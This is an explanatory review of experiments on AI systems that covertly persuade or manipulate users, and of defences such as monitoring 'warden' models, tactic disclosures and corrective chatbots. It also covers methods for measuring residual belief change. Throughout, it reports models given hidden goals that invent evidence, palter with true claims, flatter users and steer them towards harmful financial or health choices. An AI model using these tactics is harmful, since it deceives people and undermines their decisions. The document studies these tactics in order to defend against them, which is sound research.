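# Measuring whether hostile AI persuasion has been neutralised in a user

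## Hostile persuasion, defensive influence and one measured case

Hostile AI persuasion is an attempt by an AI system to change a person's belief or decision, for ends the person does not share, by deceiving them or getting round their reasoning. Each such attempt is an *attack*. For example, a chatbot might invent a scandal to turn an undecided voter against a candidate, or invent a shortage to hurry a sale. A *defence* is anything the person's own AI assistant says or does to prevent or undo the effect of an attack. The assistant might warn the person beforehand, rebut the false claims afterwards, or show where the argument went wrong.

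Researchers have measured how far an AI system can shift people's beliefs, and they have begun to measure how far a correction can shift them back. It is much less clear where a belief must end up for the attack to count as neutralised, partly because a defence is also an attempt to change someone's mind.

### What makes persuasion hostile

The definition of an attack has two parts, the ends and the means, and an attempt must meet both. A salesperson on commission wants something the customer has no stake in, but is only persuading if they stick to accurate figures. A surgeon may describe an operation as having a 90 per cent survival rate, knowing that patients agree less readily when told of a 10 per cent fatality rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) records that philosophers dispute whether this is manipulation, but it is not an attack under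 this definition so long as the surgeon wants what the patient wants.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by the means used. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. On this account, deception is a special case of manipulation in which someone deliberately plants a false belief. Much manipulation involves no deception. For example, someone who plays on a friend's guilt to get a favour may leave the friend with no false belief.

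"Getting round" a person's reasoning is harder to define. On the strictest reading, the influence has to skip deliberation altogether, as subliminal advertising is popularly imagined to do. Hardly any real tactic would qualify, since the target of a guilt trip or an exaggerated sales pitch still deliberates, but badly. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more loosely as hidden influence, which a person is unaware of and could not easily become aware of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this account has trouble with nagging and peer pressure, which people commonly call manipulative and which everyone notices. Radim Belohrad holds that the intention is hidden, rather than the influence itself. People may know that someone is trying to influence them but not know the purpose, and so never ask whether they ought to resist.

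Belohrad's version fits chatbots rather well. A user can see that the system is making a case, but cannot see the instructions behind it.

In practice, persuasion mixes good and bad means. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites solid evidence for exercise but also shames the client's body. An attack can likewise mix true and useful information with deceit, so a defence that removed every trace of the conversation would remove that information too.

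*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harm. *Process harm* is the wrong that manipulation does to a person's ability to deliberate, whether or not it works. Manipulation causes *outcome harm* only if it changes what the person believes or does in a way that goes against their interests. Either kind can occur alone. Someone who sees through a confidence trick has suffered process harm but no outcome harm. To illustrate outcome harm without process harm, El-Sayed and colleagues imagine an adult who is persuaded by honest arguments to give a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

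In the experiments too, the two kinds of harm, manipulative tactics and changed beliefs, did not reliably occur together. Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, gave the company's Gemini 3 Pro model a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one condition they also told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. On policy topics, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies with that instruction and 8.8 per cent without it. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed participants' beliefs about policy, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less belief change. The number of manipulative tactics is therefore a poor guide to how much an attack has changed someone's beliefs. A defence that restores a user's belief may repair the outcome, but it does not undo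 the deceit.

### How researchers measure a change of belief

Researchers usually measure *credence*, which is how likely a person thinks a claim is to be true. They typically ask the person to rate the claim from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), with 50 meaning complete uncertainty, before and after the conversation.

A change between the two answers does not by itself show that the conversation caused it. Suppose a hundred people talk to a chatbot and their average credence rises by ten points. The chatbot may have caused the rise, but so may that week's news, or simply spending ten minutes thinking about the subject. Researchers therefore add a control group, which answers the same questions without receiving the treatment being tested, and assign people to the groups at random. The groups should then be alike on average in everything else, including politics and gullibility,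 so a difference between them at the end that is larger than chance would produce was caused by the treatment.

Akbulut and colleagues assigned about a third of their 10,101 participants to read one-sided cards instead of talking to the model. Their results therefore show the effect of a conversation with a slanted AI relative to slanted reading, not relative to no exposure. This baseline mattered most in the health experiments, where the cards were unusually persuasive. There, the model without explicit instructions to manipulate did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs people already leaned towards.

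The result also depends on how belief change is summarised. The same team counted a belief as "flipped" when it crossed the midpoint of the scale in the direction the model argued for. This rule counts a move from 49 to 51 but not one from 10 to 45. Average change in points avoids this problem but can hide a few people who moved a lot.

### The conspiracy experiments

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, ran three experiments with 2,724 people. They exposed the same participants to something close to an attack and then something close to a defence, and had them rate their credence before, between and after the two.

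Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it. The researchers kept only participants whose first rating was between 25 and 75, so the results provide little evidence about committed believers or firm sceptics. They then randomly assigned each participant to talk to an AI arguing for or against the theory. Participants sent at most ten messages and then rated the theory again.

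People who had talked to the AI arguing for the theory then went through a correction. They read an on-screen notice saying that the AI might have given them false or misleading information, and had to answer questions to show that they had understood it. They then talked to a second AI, which had the first AI's instructions and the full transcript of the first conversation. Its task was to identify the false claims and rebut each one in detail. Participants then gave a third rating. The first experiment took 26 minutes on average.

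Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. The AI promoting the conspiracy raised average credence by 13.7 points, and the correction lowered it by 17.7 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. These changes were estimated separately, so they do not add up exactly. Study 2 used the ordinary GPT-4o, which argued for conspiracies just as readily. Credence rose by 11.9 points, fell by 14.6 after the correction, and finished 3.2 below where it had started.

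These results are encouraging for anyone building a defence, but they come from unusually favourable conditions. The correcting AI had access to exactly what the attacker had said and what it was trying to do, whereas a user's own assistant may have access to none of the conversation. The correction also both revealed the deception and rebutted the claims, and the study design cannot separate the two effects. Some participants may have lowered their rating mainly because the researchers had just told them that they had been talking to a misleading AI.

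Participants' belief in other conspiracies, measured with a 15-item questionnaire, also rose after the AI had argued for one conspiracy and fell after it had argued against one. Trust in AI rose in both groups. In Study 1 it rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale among people the AI had pushed towards a conspiracy, and by 0.37 points among those it had pushed away from one. The first group also rated the AI's arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative, and both groups rated their AIs as about equally unbiased.

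All of those ratings came before the correction. The third rating covered only the chosen conspiracy theory, so we don't know whether the correction also undid the spillover or the extra trust. A defence could pass a test on the belief being measured without reversing the attack's effect on related beliefs.

In Study 3, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, whether it argued for or against a conspiracy theory. This made the AI much less persuasive when it argued for conspiracies, and in about 15 per cent of those cases it did not advocate for the theory at all. It still raised credence by about 5 points on average, with claims that an automated fact-checker scored at 90 out of 100 for accuracy. Psychologists call the use of true statements to create a false impression *paltering*. A correction that works by rebutting false claims would have little to rebut.

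An AI can argue for the right conclusion and still use unsound methods. If it invents evidence to correct a user's false belief, it is using an attacker's methods for a good end. In Study 1, the fact-checker gave scores below 40 out of 100 to about one in ten of the claims made against the conspiracies and about one in five of the claims in favour.

The experiments had no untreated group. Because participants were randomly assigned, it is safe to conclude that the direction of the AI's arguments caused the gap between the two groups, which was roughly 25 points in each of the first two studies. But it is unclear how much each AI contributed to that gap, because nobody rated the theory twice with no persuasion in between. For the same reason, it is unclear why participants ended 5.8 points below their starting point after the correction. The correction might have pushed them too far, or they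 might equally have drifted down anyway after thinking about the theory for half an hour.

In Study 1, people who talked only to the AI arguing against the theory finished about 12 points below where they started, roughly twice the drop among people who went through the attack and then the correction. The attack may have had some effect that the correction did not undo. But the two AIs arguing against the conspiracy had different tasks, one disputing the theory as a whole and the other rebutting particular claims, so the comparison is only suggestive.

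Costello and colleagues describe that 12-point drop as replicating earlier work by three members of the team. That work, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), found that talking to an AI lowered believers' credence in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent. *Science*, which published the paper, issued an expression of concern in 2026. Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and size, but the journal was still checking. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the findings in two independent experiments,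 according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The finding is probably sound, but it concerns people who already believed a conspiracy theory, so it cannot substitute for an untreated group of undecided people in the newer experiments.

The second limit is that participants gave their last rating immediately after the correction, so we can't tell whether the correction's effect outlasts that of the attack. The 2024 paper reported an effect that was still present two months later, but that was the effect of arguing people out of beliefs they already held, which is a separate matter.

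### A participant who went from 49 to 99

One participant in these experiments considered the theory that the government controls people's behaviour with "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly hidden in the vapour trails of aircraft, and put its likelihood at 49. The AI endorsed the theory at once, citing alleged classified documents and laboratory findings of metals in air samples, and echoed the participant's growing moral outrage. By the end, the participant was calling on everyone to stand up and demand change, and rated the theory at 99. Everyone the AI had pushed towards a conspiracy theory then went through the correction. Suppose the correction lowered this participant's rating to 10.

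There is a strong case for counting that as success. The theory is false, so 10 is a better answer than 49, and whoever wanted to convert the person would have failed. The drop below 49 need not count against the correction, since a conversation with a well-informed friend might have taken the same person to 10 without any attack.

A defender should worry about how the participant reached the final rating of 10. Within a single session, the participant would have moved 50 points because one AI made a confident case, then 89 points because another did. The final rating might reflect an understanding of what was wrong with the evidence, or a habit of agreeing with whichever system spoke last. A participant with that understanding and one with that habit would give the same rating today but behave very differently in the next attack.

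At least five answers to the question of what counts as success are worth taking seriously, and they do not all give the same verdict on someone who goes from 49 to 99 to 10:

- The defence has worked if the attacker fails to get the belief or action it was after, and a rating of 10 passes that test easily.
- It has worked if the user now believes what they would have believed had the attack never happened, which could mean 49, 10 or something in between.
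- It has worked if the user would still approve of the belief after adequate information and thought, knowing that an attack and a correction had both helped to produce it.
- It has worked if the user's confidence fits the evidence, in which case the starting point of 49 was never the right place to return to.
- It has worked if the user can again be moved by good reasons and resist bad ones, whatever number they report.

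## Stopping the attacker from getting what it wanted

The easiest standard for a defence to meet is that the user doesn't do what the attacker wanted, such as choose a certain fund, hand over some files or accept a certain claim. By this standard, it doesn't matter what the user believes instead, or why.

The standard is popular partly because it is easy to apply. Researchers write the attacker's instructions, so they know its goal and can check whether it succeeded. In most recent experiments on AI manipulation, they count the users who made the choice the attacker was pushing or measure how far users' beliefs moved towards the attacker's position.

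For some attacks, whether the attacker got what it wanted is almost all that matters. If a coding assistant tries to get access to every file in a user's home directory and the user refuses, the files are safe, whatever the user now thinks of the assistant. This measure works less well when the attacker wants to change a belief, or when the defence has side effects.

### A second AI that advises the user

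*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence called a *warden*, a second language model that reads the user's conversation with another AI as it happens. After each of the other AI's messages, the warden either stays silent or sends the user a short private note with a warning and a concrete suggestion. It cannot block or edit anything or see the other AI's private reasoning, and the user is free to ignore it.

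The researchers recruited 120 people, each of whom made four decisions with an AI's help. The AI had a hidden goal in two of them, picked at random, and was honest in the other two. Some participants had a warden for all four decisions, and the rest had none. The attacker was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

An attack succeeded if the participant's final decision matched the hidden goal. That happened 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent of the time with one. The size of the drop depended on the decision:

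| Decision | What the attacker wanted | Drop in attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two candidates to hire | The weaker candidate | 19 points |
| Which of three funds to invest in | A worse fund with a high broker's fee | 45 points |
| Which files to share with a coding assistant | Access to the whole home directory | 39 points |
| Which strategy to pitch to a board | A bold plan that might well pay less | 38 points |

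The drop in the hiring scenario was small enough to be chance. The others were not.

Some of the remaining 30.4 per cent would have picked the weaker candidate or the worse fund without an attacker. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, measured how common such choices are. They gave 233 people financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI and rated them again.

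On the financial problems, people who talked to an AI with a hidden goal moved to a harmful option in 61.4 per cent of cases. People who talked to a neutral AI that was trying to help did so in 28.3 per cent of cases (the paper's abstract gives 35.8). On the emotional problems, the rates were 42.3 and 12.8 per cent. So about half of the attacker's apparent success on the financial problems might have happened with a neutral AI too.

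A defence should aim to reduce the rate at which people choose what the attacker wanted to the rate seen with an honest assistant, which is usually above zero. A warden that pushed the rate lower would be talking people out of choices they would have made anyway.

### False alarms with honest assistants

A warden could almost eliminate the attacker's success by telling users to refuse everything. To check for this, Wachowiak and colleagues also counted how often people using an honest assistant made the sensible decision, such as hiring the stronger candidate. That rate was 8.6 points lower with a warden than without one.

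The warden did most of this damage in the hiring and investment scenarios. An honest hiring consultant discusses the strengths and weaknesses of both candidates, and the warden too often flagged this as steering. In one case it flagged the consultant for raising doubts about a candidate just after the user had expressed a preference for that person, although that is a good time to raise them.

In the investment scenario, participants aimed to maximise their returns, and the honest broker favoured the fund with the best expected return. Some participants were already inclined to avoid the worst case. The warden encouraged this and suggested that the broker's interest in expected returns might be manipulative. The warden was meant to protect these users, but it led some of them to make a worse decision.

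The other two scenarios are less clear. Users with a warden were less willing to give an honest coding assistant access to a folder it had good reason to see. But they usually offered narrower access instead, such as uploading particular files, which many security experts would call an improvement. In the board pitch, the warden moved users who had an honest assistant towards the better choice.

Whether a warden is worth having depends on how many of a user's conversations are attacks. Call that fraction *p*, and suppose that falling for an attack costs the user as much as missing a good decision. The warden prevents 35.0 bad decisions in every 100 attacks and causes 8.6 in every 100 honest conversations. It does more good than harm if

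35.0 × *p* > 8.6 × (1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above about 0.20. At least one conversation in five would have to be an attack, and for most people that is surely far too high. But the costs are rarely equal. If falling for an attack is ten times as costly as missing a good decision, the threshold drops to about 2.4 per cent. A warden might therefore make sense for bank transfers and be a nuisance when choosing a restaurant.

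These thresholds are rough. The study included only about 240 conversations with honest assistants, so the 8.6-point figure could be off by about ten points in either direction. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations in which language models played the users. In those simulations, the warden cut the attacker's success by 22.3 points and good decisions with honest agents by 14.8, which puts the threshold at about 40 per cent if both harms are weighted equally. Simulated users followed the warden's advice against attackers much more closely than people did, so I would not treat the 40 per cent figure as an estimate for humans.

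### Showing users how the attacker works

The warden often told people what to do. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface, DISARM, that instead describes the attack and leaves the response to the user. Each of the 488 participants chose a topic to ask an AI about, such as managing money. The AI had instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as high-risk financial decisions, without revealing that it had an agenda.

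About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The rest saw a warning, after the AI's third reply, that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and showed the name of the tactic and the hidden motive it might serve.

Before and after the conversation, participants rated their credence in a claim the AI was trying to make them believe. The interface worked very well on this measure, as average credence rose by 15.3 points without the disclosures and by 3.3 points with them.

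Other measures showed less change. Participants' confidence in their answer rose by about 11 points whether or not they had seen the disclosures that their adviser was manipulative.

The disclosures also reduced trust more than they reduced willingness to follow the advice. On a seven-point scale, people who saw them rated the AI's intentions 1.5 points lower (0.84 standard deviations) and were 1.0 point less inclined to act on its advice (0.52 standard deviations). Some people evidently concluded that the AI had ulterior motives but still planned to take some of its advice.

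DISARM's disclosures came from the attacker itself, an advantage no real defence can count on. Before each reply, the manipulative AI wrote a plan naming its tactic and motive, and the interface showed both to the user. Smith and colleagues had first tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, but when two of them independently labelled 100 replies, they agreed only moderately. A language model's labels matched theirs barely more often than chance.

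The experiment shows what accurate disclosures can do, but not whether anyone can produce them. It also had no honest AI for comparison, so it gives no estimate of the harm from false alarms.

Smith and colleagues are themselves wary of treating the smaller belief shift as the whole of success. They recommend keeping several outcomes apart:

- whether the user recognises the manipulation
- whether the user's trust in the AI adjusts
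- whether the user's beliefs or behaviour change less
- whether the user is able to resist
- whether the AI stops manipulating
- whether the user gets out of the conversation.

Their experiment could not test the last of these because participants had to send at least seven messages. They worry that an interface like theirs could make people feel safe enough to keep talking to a manipulative AI.

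### Resisting without noticing

Recognising manipulation is surprisingly separate from resisting it. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At ten fixed points, the chatbot tried a manipulative move, such as flattery, a slanted comparison between brands or a claim to have human memories. Each move came with a choice, and the researchers counted how often people went along with the chatbot.

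The defence was a cartoon dog that sat beside the chat. Participants fell into five groups of 30:

| Defence | Went along with the chatbot |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on manipulative tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat, which the user could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat, which required a written reply | 63.0% |

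Only the dismissable warnings had a statistically significant effect. In one choice, the chatbot favoured a hotel that was more expensive and worse rated than its neighbour. Half of the people with no defence picked it, compared with 13 per cent of those who got the dismissable warnings.

The researchers had expected the required reply to work best because it forces people to stop and think. It may have distracted them instead, but the two kinds of warning did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that requiring a reply is worse.

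Participants could also flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80 per cent never flagged any of the scripted moves. None of the defences significantly increased flagging or the amount of manipulation people reported afterwards, though with 30 people in a group, the study could easily have missed a modest increase. Still, the dismissable warnings seem to have changed what people did without making them much more aware of what the chatbot was doing.

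Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor that comments on another AI's messages is a second layer of persuasion, and that someone with bad motives could use it to steer people.

The model behind the dog used only the text, and its alerts differed from the researchers' script on about one reply in five. Most of these mismatches were false alarms, where the researchers had planned no manipulation. The study never tested a chatbot that was honest throughout, so some of the fall in compliance may reflect general caution about suggestions, including good ones.

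### Beliefs and actions

An attacker may want to change what a user believes, what the user does, or both, and a defence can stop one without stopping the other. Akbulut and colleagues measured both in their Google DeepMind experiments, where the comparison group read one-sided cards.

They counted how many of the people who initially disagreed with the AI switched to its side, and how many of the rest moved at least halfway from their first rating to the AI's end of the scale. If that end was 100, someone who started at 60 would have to reach 80.

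Participants then had two opportunities to act. One involved no money, such as signing a petition or agreeing to speak to a financial adviser. In the other, they could donate some of their bonus to a campaign group, invest it or give it up for a trial of a food supplement. The campaign groups and supplements were fictitious, but participants did not know that when they decided.

These are the results for the version of the AI that had instructions to use manipulative tactics, worked out from the paper's counts:

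| Topic | Changed sides: AI | Changed sides: cards | Committed money: AI | Committed money: cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 31% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance | 65% | 35% | 62% | 52% |
| Health | 55% | 46% | 11% | 10% |

The AI changed more minds than the cards did on all three topics, but it clearly increased spending only in finance. The columns are not strictly comparable, because everyone could spend money but only people who began on the other side could change sides. Even so, researchers would overestimate how much these attacks got people to do if they measured only beliefs, and might conclude that the policy attacks had failed if they measured only donations.

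To be a useful measure, an action must also be the one the attacker wanted. In the finance task, participants staked their bonus on whatever mix of funds they had just chosen. Under the paper's definition, someone who rejected the AI's advice and staked their bonus on their own choice would also seem to count as having taken the action.

In the policy experiments, using more tricks did not mean changing more minds, so counting the attacker's tricks is a poor substitute for measuring outcomes. One likely reason is that only some tricks were associated with more belief change. Disparaging a group of people or casting doubt on sources such as the news media was, but appealing to fear or guilt was not.

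These are only correlations. The model may have used fear and guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. The counts are also imprecise because they were made by a language model, which was about 95 per cent accurate on clear examples but only 57 per cent on a set with many borderline ones.

Another possible reason is that a one-sided case from a seemingly helpful adviser is persuasive enough without psychological tactics. Sabour and colleagues gave two AIs the same kind of hidden goal and gave one of them a set of established psychological tactics as well. The tactics made almost no difference to how often people moved to a harmful option.

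One exception was the health task, where 55 per cent of people changed sides when the DeepMind model had instructions to manipulate, compared with 41 per cent when it did not. But the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so we don't know which tactics, if any, caused the difference.

### Three hard cases

A user might turn down the fund an attacker is promoting but come away convinced that every adviser is a liar. The defence succeeded if the only test is whether the attacker got what it wanted, but the same user may later ignore a genuine fraud warning from their bank.

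The DISARM experiment found a mild version of this. Participants trusted AI assistants less after the researchers had revealed the manipulation to everyone than they had at the start. Agreement that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind fell by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale among those who had seen the disclosures, and by 0.06 among the rest. Some loss of trust is reasonable in people who have just met a dishonest AI, so the drop isn't necessarily a fault in the defence. But a test that measures only whether the attacker achieved its goal would miss even a much larger drop. Testing users with honest assistants as well, as in the warden study, would catch some of it.

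The opposite problem arises when a user does what the attacker wants for good reasons of their own. In the Watchdog experiment, the chatbot sometimes complimented the user's taste before making a suggestion, and people accepted 77 per cent of these suggestions. Someone who agreed to visit a museum because they love museums still counted as having given in to flattery.

Comparing randomly assigned groups deals with part of this problem. Museum lovers should be about equally common in each group, so they raise both compliance rates without changing the difference between them. But this works only if the defence doesn't change what museum lovers choose. If it talks them out of going, its score improves even though it has only kept them from a museum they wanted to visit. Comparing groups also can't show whether a particular person who said yes was manipulated.

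The same scoring can also make a defence look more effective than it is. Poonsiriwong and colleagues counted unanswered choices as resistance, and people left 18 per cent of the choices unanswered at the final step of the two tasks. An attacker gets nothing from a user who stops answering, but that user may have stopped out of boredom.

The standard is least reliable when researchers or defenders are wrong about what the attacker wants. Suppose an AI spreads a false story about vote counting to make people feel that nobody can know who won. The user's assistant rebuts the story, and the user stops believing it but decides that all the sources are probably lying. A test of belief in the story would count this as a successful defence, even though the attacker got what it wanted.

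Averaging people's ratings can hide the effect of this kind of attack. Suppose half of a group starts with a credence of 80 in some claim and the other half with 20, and the attack moves everyone to 50. The average is 50 before and after, so the attack appears to have had no effect. To detect it, researchers would have to measure how far each person's rating is from 50, or ask separately how sure people are.

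None of these experiments gave the attacker the goal of confusing the user. The nearest evidence is the DeepMind finding about casting doubt on other sources, where doubt was a means of winning a policy argument. An experiment in which doubt is the goal would be worth running, because some defences might make that attack worse. An assistant that answers every falsehood with another warning could leave the user trusting nobody, like the investor who ignores the bank. Whether the defence succeeded would depend on what the attacker wanted, which the user's assistant usually has to guess outside an experiment.

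## Returning the user to the belief they would have held without the attack

Researchers can also judge a defence without knowing what the attacker wanted. They count it as a success if the user ends up with the credence they would now have if the attack had never happened, which is called the user's *counterfactual belief*. Any part of the attack's effect that remains after the defence is *residue*, and any movement the defence causes past the counterfactual belief is *overshoot*.

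The user's *prior belief*, the credence they reported before the attack, is already recorded. It is a good substitute for the belief they would have held without the attack only if nothing else would have changed their mind in the meantime.

### When the news changes everyone's mind

Suppose a gunman shoots at a politician. On Monday, a user thinks there is a 30% chance that the gunman had inside help, and that evening a hostile AI persuades the user to raise the estimate to 60%. On Wednesday, investigators publish strong evidence that the gunman acted alone, and people who never encountered the hostile AI lower their estimates from 30% to 10% on average. The user's assistant then brings the user back to 30%.

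Without the attack, the user would probably be at about 10 by now, so 20 points of its effect remain, even though a comparison with the prior belief suggests the assistant has removed all of it. Using the prior belief can also cause the opposite error. If investigators had arrested a guard on Wednesday and everyone else had moved to 70, a defence that returned the user to 30 would have undone a well-founded change of mind.

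Beliefs about events such as an assassination attempt form quickly. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb et al., 2026) cites a survey from the week after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, in which half of Americans had already heard the claim that it was staged. The paper's own experiment began three days after the shooting. In one group, an AI argued against each participant's theory about the event, while a control group talked to an AI about something unrelated. The groups took part over the same days, so any news that broke during the study would have reached both.

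The longer the gap between the two ratings, the more a control group matters. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some, the chatbot had instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used the same chatbot without those instructions. Both groups lived through the same eight weeks of economic news, so the second group's final attitudes are a fair estimate of what the first group would have thought without the persuasion.

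### An experiment with four groups

Nobody can observe what a particular person would have believed without the attack, but random assignment lets researchers estimate the average for a group. To test a defence this way, they need four groups, one for each combination of attack or no attack and defence or no defence.

Write *Y*(*a*,*d*) for a group's mean credence at the end, where *a* is 1 if the group met the attack and *d* is 1 if it had the defence. Here are some invented results for a claim the attacker wants people to believe:

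| | No defence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | *Y*(0,0) = 40 | *Y*(0,1) = 38 |
| Attack | *Y*(1,0) = 55 | *Y*(1,1) = 43 |

Four quantities follow:

- The attack effect is *A* = *Y*(1,0) − *Y*(0,0), here 15 points.
- The residue is *R* = *Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,0), here 3 points. A negative value means overshoot.
- The side effect is *S* = *Y*(0,1) − *Y*(0,0), here −2 points. It is what the defence does to people whom nobody has attacked.
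- The neutralised share is 1 − *R*/*A*, here 80 per cent.

The group that has the defence but no attack is needed to measure *S*, although *A* and *R* do not depend on it. Suppose a defence makes everyone 15 points more doubtful of whatever they have just discussed. It would cancel this attack exactly, giving a residue of zero and a neutralised share of 100 per cent. It would also lower credence by 15 points after every honest conversation, which only *S* would show.

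Researchers must also decide what "no attack" means. If the attacker approached the user unprompted, the natural comparison is an unrelated conversation. If the user was seeking advice, they would have got it from someone else without the attack, so the comparison should be a conversation with an honest assistant on the same subject. The choice affects the result. In the Trump study, the AI lowered credence by 7.0 points relative to an unrelated conversation, but by 5.6 points relative to a list of the facts known so far.

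Few experiments have all four groups. Reed Orchinik and David Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned a random subset of participants about AI persuasion, then had everyone talk to an AI that tried to change their views. That design shows how much the warning helped, but not how much of the attack's effect remained. Velez and colleagues compared people with and without the attack, but didn't test a defence.

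The warden experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, in which a second AI advised the user, comes closest, but its baseline was honest assistants rather than no attack. It also measured decisions rather than beliefs, and the researchers counted choices the attacker wanted in one condition and good choices in the other. Someone who misses the best of three funds has not necessarily picked the one the attacker was pushing, so the published figures cannot be used directly in these formulas.

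### When the neutralised share misleads

The neutralised share conveniently puts attacks of different sizes on one scale, but it does not show how much of an attack's effect remains. A defence that removes 90 per cent of a 40-point attack leaves 4 points, while one that removes half of a 4-point attack leaves only 2.

The share is also unreliable when the attack has little effect. Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), with an uncertainty range from zero to about twice that estimate. If the study had tested a defence, dividing the effect that remained by such an uncertain number could have given almost any share.

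The share exceeds 100 per cent when the defence overshoots. If an attack adds 12 points and the defence leaves people 6 points below their counterfactual belief, the share is 150 per cent, which readers might mistake for a better result than 100. An average residue of zero can also result from large errors in opposite directions that cancel out. Researchers should report *A*, *R* and *S* in points, along with the spread of individual ratings, and treat the share as a supplement.

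### Reworking the DISARM result

In the DISARM experiment, an interface exposed a manipulative AI's tactics. The main result Smith and colleagues reported was that these disclosures reduced belief shift by 78 per cent. This figure is a neutralised share, although they did not use that term. Average credence rose by 15.30 points without the disclosures and by 3.30 points with them, and 1 − 3.30/15.30 is 0.78.

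Everyone in that experiment met the attacker, so it measured neither *Y*(0,0) nor *Y*(0,1). The 12-point difference between the two groups is sound because the researchers assigned people at random. But treating 78 per cent as a neutralised share assumes that, without an attack, people would have given the same average rating both times.

The way topics were chosen gives a reason to doubt that. Participants first rated eight statements, and the software then offered them the topics on which their ratings of belief and confidence were lowest. Any rating reflects both a settled view and chance, such as a passing mood or a hasty reading of the question. Someone's lowest ratings tend to be ones that chance pushed down, so a second rating will usually be somewhat higher even if nothing has happened in between. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*, and it is also why the students who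 do worst in one exam tend to do a little better in the next.

Suppose, purely as an assumption, that regression to the mean accounts for 3 points of the rise in each group. The attack effect is then 12.30 points, the residue is 0.30, and the neutralised share is about 98 per cent. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

| Assumed change without an attack | Attack effect | Residue | Neutralised share |
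|---|---|---|---|
| −3 points | 18.3 | 6.3 | 66% |
| 0 | 15.3 | 3.3 | 78% |
| +3 points | 12.3 | 0.3 | 98% |
| +5 points | 10.3 | −1.7 | 117% |

The same data are therefore compatible with a defence that left a third of the effect in place and with one that overshot.

A rise of 3 points is plausible, but nobody measured it. In Smith and colleagues' analysis, people who started 10 points apart in the same group ended about 7.5 points apart on average. If all of that narrowing were regression to the mean, ratings would on average move a quarter of the way back to the usual level. For a 3-point rise, the selected ratings would have to start about 12 points below that level. They averaged about 36, so the usual level would have to be about 48, which is quite possible. But the attack may have caused some of the narrowing, because someone who starts at 20 has more room to rise than someone who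 starts at 60.

Researchers can measure regression to the mean by including an unattacked group. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) recruited people who believed a conspiracy theory and kept only those who rated it at 50 or above, which makes later ratings likely to regress downward. The control group talked to an AI about the medical system, firefighters or whether cats or dogs make better companions. Credence in the theory fell by 1.4 points in that group and by 14.6 points among people whose AI argued against the theory. Regression could therefore explain only about a tenth of the 14.6-point fall.

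That 1.4 can't simply be carried over to DISARM, which used a different selection rule. It also has limited bearing on the earlier experiments in which a correction left people 5.8 points below their starting credence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, the current version of that paper, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) say they left out an untreated group because controls in earlier studies had barely moved. But the controls in *Just the Facts* were believers who started at around 80, whereas these participants were undecided.

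### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a research team runs the four groups and finds no statistically significant difference between people who had both the attack and the defence and people who had neither. This result does not establish that the defence neutralised the attack.

A significance test assesses whether a difference is too large to put down to chance. In a small study, chance can produce large differences, so researchers who want to find no significant difference are more likely to succeed if they recruit fewer people. With 20 people in each group and a standard deviation of 22 points, any remaining difference below about 14 points would count as "not significant". A defence that removed none of an attack's 12-point effect would pass more often than not.

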